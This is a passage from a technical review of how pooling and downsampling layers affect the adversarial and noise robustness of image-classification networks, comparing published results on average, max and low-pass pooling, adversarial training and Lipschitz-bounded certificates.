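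An all-zero image is about the worst input for max pooling, because all the values in the map are equal and max pooling always selects the one with the largest noise value. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* calculates the mean squared error after pooling for noise with variance 1. If all the values are equal, the error after max pooling is 1.6 for a 2 by 2 window and 4.7 for a 6 by 6 window. At the other extreme, where one value clearly exceeds the others, max pooling passes on that value with its noise, and the error is 1 for any window size. Average pooling reduces the error to 0.25 and 0.03 for the same two windows, whatever the values are.

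For the test on real images, Xu and colleagues trained 18-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between a network's outputs for clean and perturbed images. They varied the size of the last feature map by removing or adding strides in earlier layers, then attacked the networks with 20 steps of PGD. In both training and testing, the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. The last column below is accuracy under attack divided by accuracy without an attack.

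| Last feature map | Final pooling | No attack | PGD attack | Correct answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 by 2 | average | 78.5% | 49.1% | 62% |
| 2 by 2 | max | 79.4% | 47.3% | 60% |
| 4 by 4 (standard) | average | 82.6% | 53.5% | 65% |
| 4 by 4 (standard) | max | 81.5% | 53.3% | 65% |
| 8 by 8 | average | 84.1% | 55.4% | 66% |
| 8 by 8 | max | 81.1% | 52.9% | 65% |
| 16 by 16 | average | 82.7% | 55.0% | 66% |
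| 16 by 16 | max | 78.6% | 50.2% | 64% |

In the standard network, average and max pooling performed almost the same. With an 8 by 8 map, average pooling was 2.5 percentage points more accurate under attack, but it was also 3 points more accurate without one. Nearly the same share of correct answers survived the attack, so most of that advantage comes from better classification in general. The gap was wider on ImageNette, with images of 128 by 128 pixels. Accuracy under attack was 47.1% with average pooling and 41.2% with max pooling, and the share of correct answers that survived was 54% and 49%, respectively.

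The results show that average pooling is a sensible default for a defender who trains adversarially, and that larger feature maps help a little but require more computation in the later layers. Because every network in these comparisons went through adversarial training, the results don't show how much of pooling's initial protection survives ordinary training.

### Noise is not an attacker

The tests in *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* did use ordinary training. The researchers replaced the max pooling layer near the input of ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network, with either average pooling or a layer that keeps one fixed value per window, as striding does. They trained each version on five sets of photographs and then tested it on images with added Gaussian noise.

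| Test accuracy under noise | Max pooling | One fixed value | Average pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 41.8% | 42.3% | 49.3% |
| Caltech-101 (objects) | 57.2% | 56.7% | 60.8% |
| Aircraft | 27.3% | 24.7% | 43.1% |
| Birds | 26.1% | 25.6% | 26.8% |
| Cars | 42.2% | 46.9% | 51.2% |

Average pooling did best on all five, by 16 points on aircraft and by less than one point on birds. So pooling still reduces noise after training, at least when the pooling layer is close to the input, with few trained layers before it.

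An attacker can get around this protection by shifting all the values in a window together. The attacker can also pick the pattern that the surrounding layers amplify most, whereas random noise spreads over thousands of patterns, with very little in that one. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* limits its conclusions to Gaussian noise and explicitly excludes adversarial perturbations.

### Aliasing and low-pass pooling

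Other researchers attribute part of the vulnerability to aliasing, which can occur when a network downsamples by discarding pixels. Fine detail then reappears as coarse detail that was never in the image. For example, if a row of values repeats 2, −1, −1, keeping every second value gives 2, −1, −1 again, but each kept value now stands for two pixels, so a pattern three pixels long has become one six pixels long. Later layers can't distinguish the false pattern from a real one, so an attacker can imitate broad shapes with fine, inconspicuous changes.

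Averaging neighbouring pairs instead gives 0.5, 0.5, −1, the same false six-pixel wave at half strength, so average pooling weakens aliasing without removing it. A grid that keeps every second pixel can only represent waves at least four original pixels long, so preventing aliasing requires removing shorter waves before dropping pixels. Grabinski (2025), in *Multifaceted Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks and Novel Fourier Modules*, describes a layer that does this exactly. It applies a Fourier transform to the feature map, removes the waves that are too short and transforms the rest back onto a grid half as wide and half as high.

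Low-pass pooling of this kind lets through different perturbations than average pooling but has the same built-in damping. If it leaves the brightness of an image unchanged, a 2 by 2 reduction multiplies the l2 norm of the gradient by ½ on the backward pass. Tests of low-pass pooling therefore also provide evidence about whether a damping factor survives training.

Grabinski first compared the standard layers in small networks trained on handwritten digits. After ordinary training, networks with strided convolution, max pooling and average pooling all scored 0% under AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks introduced by Croce and Hein. The attack could change each value by 0.3 of the pixel range, which is too much for the test to reveal small differences. After adversarial training with the fast gradient sign method, the mean scores were 55% for striding, 25% for max pooling and 56% for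 average pooling. But each mean came from only three networks, and the standard deviations for striding and average pooling were 39 and 36 points, so the one-point difference between them isn't meaningful.

Average pooling also showed about twice as much aliasing as strided convolution after ordinary training, plausibly because a strided convolution can learn to filter out fine detail before it skips pixels. In the same dissertation, Grabinski found much less aliasing in adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks than in ordinary ones, mainly in their early layers. Adversarial training may reduce aliasing as a side effect, so this correlation alone doesn't show that aliasing causes vulnerability.

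A more direct test is to remove the aliasing. Grabinski and three co-authors did so in *FrequencyLowCut Pooling* (2022), using an 18-layer residual network that halves its feature maps three times. If the other layers had stayed the same, low-pass pooling would have made the gradient eight times smaller than striding does. After ordinary training on CIFAR-10, low-pass pooling raised accuracy under a PGD attack limited to 1/255 per value only from 7.2% to 10.0%, and lowered accuracy without an attack from 95.1% to 94.7%. The paper calls the gain marginal. The 2019 pooling experiment had a similar outcome with a different layer and architecture.

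ImageNet gives a starker result. Grabinski, Keuper and Keuper (2023), in *Fix your downsampling ASAP!*, added a smoother cut-off to low-pass pooling and tested it in five ordinarily trained architectures. These are the figures for ResNet-50, with attacks limited to 1/255 per value:

| Test | Standard downsampling | Smoothed low-pass pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Images with blur, noise, weather effects and similar corruptions | 40.8% | 50.8% |
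| Single-step attack | 36.0% | 57.7% |
| Multi-step attack | 0.07% | 0.67% |

The new layer made the network ten percentage points more accurate on corrupted images but gave it almost no protection against the multi-step attack, under which the best accuracy across all five architectures was 1.32%. Part of the improvement on corrupted images could come from differences in training, since the standard networks used ready-made weights and the others did not.

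### Preventing a collapse in adversarial training

Low-pass pooling helps far more when a defender uses the kind of adversarial training that takes the least compute, which generates each perturbation with a single gradient step. This training often fails suddenly through catastrophic overfitting, in which the network becomes robust to single-step perturbations while its accuracy under stronger attacks falls towards zero. Grabinski's dissertation found that aliasing rises sharply at the same moment.

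In *FrequencyLowCut Pooling*, the standard residual network trained on single-step adversarial images classified 90% of such images correctly, but none of the images perturbed by AutoAttack. Low-pass pooling raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 36.7%, while stopping the training early, the usual remedy, raised it to only 3.8%. In a wider network, early stopping reached 28.5% and low-pass pooling 38.4%. Ordinary blurring before downsampling did not prevent the collapse in accuracy under AutoAttack in either network.

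This benefit evidently comes mainly from keeping training from collapsing. Grabinski and colleagues repeated the comparison with perturbations limited to 8/255, and one of their three architectures trained stably even with standard downsampling. In that network, the new layer raised accuracy under PGD only from 32.5% to 33.2%. In the other two, the accuracy of the standard versions varied by about 15 points from run to run, and the new layer raised it by 12 and 14 points on average.

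Low-pass pooling with single-step training is also faster, taking 35 seconds per epoch against 115 seconds for training with PGD. *FrequencyLowCut Pooling* lists accuracies under attack of 38.4% for low-pass pooling and 40.4% for PGD training, while a more compute-intensive method that also perturbs the weights reached 49.4%. The paper labels these as AutoAttack figures, but the 38.4% matches its own PGD result for the same network, so the comparison is approximate.

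### Pooling against training method, model size and data

The tests so far allow a rough ranking. Except where noted in the table, the networks are 18-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10. Attacks are limited to 8/255 in every row but the second. DAJAT is a recent form of adversarial training that relies on stronger data augmentation.

| Change | Attack | Accuracy before and after the change |
|---|---|---|
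| Average instead of max pooling, TRADES training | PGD | 53.3% → 53.5% |
| Low-pass pooling, ordinary training | PGD, 1/255 | 7.2% → 10.0% |
| 8 by 8 instead of 4 by 4 feature map, TRADES training | AutoAttack | 49.7% → 51.2% |
| DAJAT instead of basic adversarial training | AutoAttack | 48.7% → 52.8% |
| Residual network instead of AlexNet, TRADES training | PGD | 36.6% → 53.5% |
| Low-pass pooling, single-step adversarial training | AutoAttack | 0% → 36.7% |
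| Basic adversarial training instead of ordinary training | AutoAttack | 0% → 48.7% |

Adversarial training makes the largest difference in the table, followed by overall architecture. Xu and colleagues trained AlexNet and the residual network with the same method, and the results were 17 points apart, although a 12-point difference in ordinary accuracy accounts for some of this gap. Removing one stride from AlexNet gained 5.4 points, far more than the same kind of change gained in the residual network. Poorly chosen downsampling can evidently reduce robustness considerably, but modern designs already avoid most of that loss.

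*FrequencyLowCut Pooling* compared its ImageNet network with entries on RobustBench, a public ranking of defences. All the networks were ResNet-50s, and the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 4/255. Accuracy under attack was 0% for the ordinary network, 26.2% with single-step adversarial training, and 27.3% with both single-step training and low-pass pooling. The best multi-step method reached 35.0%. At the time (2022), all the leading CIFAR-10 defences on RobustBench also trained on additional images, typically a million generated ones.

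*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, 2025) compared 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. A tenfold increase in data lowered the success rate of attacks by 3.2% on average, and a tenfold increase in model size lowered it by 13.4%. The attacks were random perturbations, masks, inserted objects, corruptions and changes of style. None of them followed the network's gradient, so these percentages aren't comparable with those in the table. The results suggest that a defender gains more from a larger model than from more data of the same quality.

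### Bounding the layers around the pooling

If trained layers undo the damping of a pooling layer, a defender can try to prevent this by limiting the Lipschitz constants of the other layers during training. A layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. The product of all the layers' constants is an upper bound L on the constant of the whole network. With the other layers limited, pooling lowers L by its full factor.

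Consider a network with a convolution, a ReLU, 2 by 2 average pooling and a final linear layer. Suppose that training keeps the Lipschitz constants of the convolution and the linear layer at 1 or below. A ReLU never increases distances. The limit is therefore

L = 1 · 1 · ½ · 1 = ½.

A perturbation of l2 norm r moves the vector of logits by at most L · r, and the difference between any two logits by at most √2 · L · r. If the top logit leads the runner-up by a margin m, no perturbation shorter than

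m / (√2 · L)

can change the answer. This is a certificate. It holds against every attack, including ones that nobody has invented yet.

With a margin of 0.3, the certified distance is 0.42 for the pooled network and 0.21 for the same network with striding, where L is 1. Changing every value of a small colour image by 1/255 gives a perturbation of length 0.22, which is within the certified distance for the pooled network but slightly beyond it for the strided one.

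The comparison assumes that both networks have the same margin. If the values in each window are unrelated, pooling typically halves the margin too, as in the earlier four-pixel calculation, and the certified distance falls back to 0.21. Bounding the layers guarantees that pooling still reduces the gradient by the same factor, but this increases the certified distance only if the classes differ in ways that averaging preserves, as with the smooth patterns discussed earlier.

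The product has to include every step between the pixels and the logits, including batch normalisation and the scaling of the input. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* illustrates this with input scaling, in which image models usually divide the pixel values of each colour channel by a fixed standard deviation. One common convention uses 0.5, while CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images with text, uses values as low as 0.26. Dividing by 0.26 instead of 0.5 makes the bound 1.91 times larger, which almost cancels the benefit of one 2 by 2 average pooling. In one CLIP model fine-tuned on pet photographs, switching to 0.5 raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 76% to 87%.

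The product is also pessimistic, because it assumes that the direction each layer stretches most is exactly the one that the previous layer delivers. In a deep network this can make the certified distance far shorter than the true one. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2023), in *Adversarial Training from Mean Field Perspective*, obtained much tighter limits for wide random networks by treating the weights statistically. In a ReLU network with L trainable layers, an attack changes the output by at most a constant times

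ε · ω^(L/2)

where ε limits the size of the perturbation and ω is proportional to the mean squared weight. He initialisation sets ω to 1. In a ten-layer network, raising ω to 1.58, which takes weights about 26% larger, would multiply the limit by ten. Kumano and colleagues also showed that adversarial training pushes the weights down, so it works against this kind of growth. Their limit relies on the weights being random, however, and can't certify a particular trained network.

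### What a fair test of pooling needs

A defence has to be tested with a strong attack. The ResNet-50 with smoothed low-pass pooling had 58% accuracy under a single-step attack but less than 1% under the multi-step attack. A layer that shrinks gradients needs particular scrutiny, because small gradients can hide the direction of an attack. One check is to rescale the logits, as Croce and Hein did, and see whether the measured robustness changes. Another is to attack without gradients, or with perturbations made for a different network. If such an attack succeeds where PGD fails, the gradients were misleading.

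Xu and colleagues ran two checks of this kind on their enlarged feature maps. They confirmed that accuracy falls to zero as the attacker's limit grows, as it should for any network that an attack can search properly. They also designed an attack on the feature maps themselves. This adds little reassurance because the attack was much weaker than the standard one, PGD. It left accuracy at about 76%, whereas PGD reduced the same network's accuracy to 55%. Their results under AutoAttack are better evidence because AutoAttack includes a search that uses no gradients.

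A fair comparison also requires networks with similar accuracy before the attack, or at least a report of how many correct answers survive, because a better classifier starts with more correct answers to lose. The perturbation must also be small enough to reveal differences between networks. At 0.3 on handwritten digits every ordinarily trained network scored zero, and at 1/255 on ImageNet nearly all did, so neither test could have detected a moderate benefit from pooling. Measuring each image's distance to the decision boundary avoids this problem if the search for the boundary is thorough.

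Finally, the measurement has to come after training and cover several runs, as it did in the 2019 experiment. Repeating that experiment with AutoAttack, at several perturbation limits and with the gradients recorded throughout training, would show much more clearly how much average pooling helps a defender who doesn't train adversarially.

### How far a defender can rely on architecture

A good argument for working on architecture is that it can improve robustness without the usual loss of ordinary accuracy. Xu and colleagues found that adding weight perturbations to basic adversarial training raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.8 points but lowered ordinary accuracy by 1.8 points. Enlarging the feature map raised both, by 1.1 points under attack and 2.0 points without one. They ran each training method five times on CIFAR-10, and both gains from enlarging the feature map were statistically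 significant for all methods but one, for which only the gain in ordinary accuracy was significant.

Architecture can determine whether adversarial training works at all. Kumano and colleagues proved that the gradients used for adversarial training vanish in deep, narrow networks without skip connections, however carefully one sets the initial weights. Networks with skip connections can train adversarially even without careful initialisation. The theory describes only the early stage of training, but low-pass pooling is a practical example of architecture having this effect, since it allows a training method that otherwise fails to work.

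These are reasons to choose an architecture well and then train it adversarially, but not to replace adversarial training with architecture, because an attacker who knows the design can look for perturbations that it lets through. In *FrequencyLowCut Pooling*, the perturbations that AutoAttack found for the standard network were mostly fine patterns, which low-pass pooling discards. Against the network with low-pass pooling, AutoAttack changed the broad structure of the image instead, and still lowered that network's accuracy from 84.8% to 36.7%.
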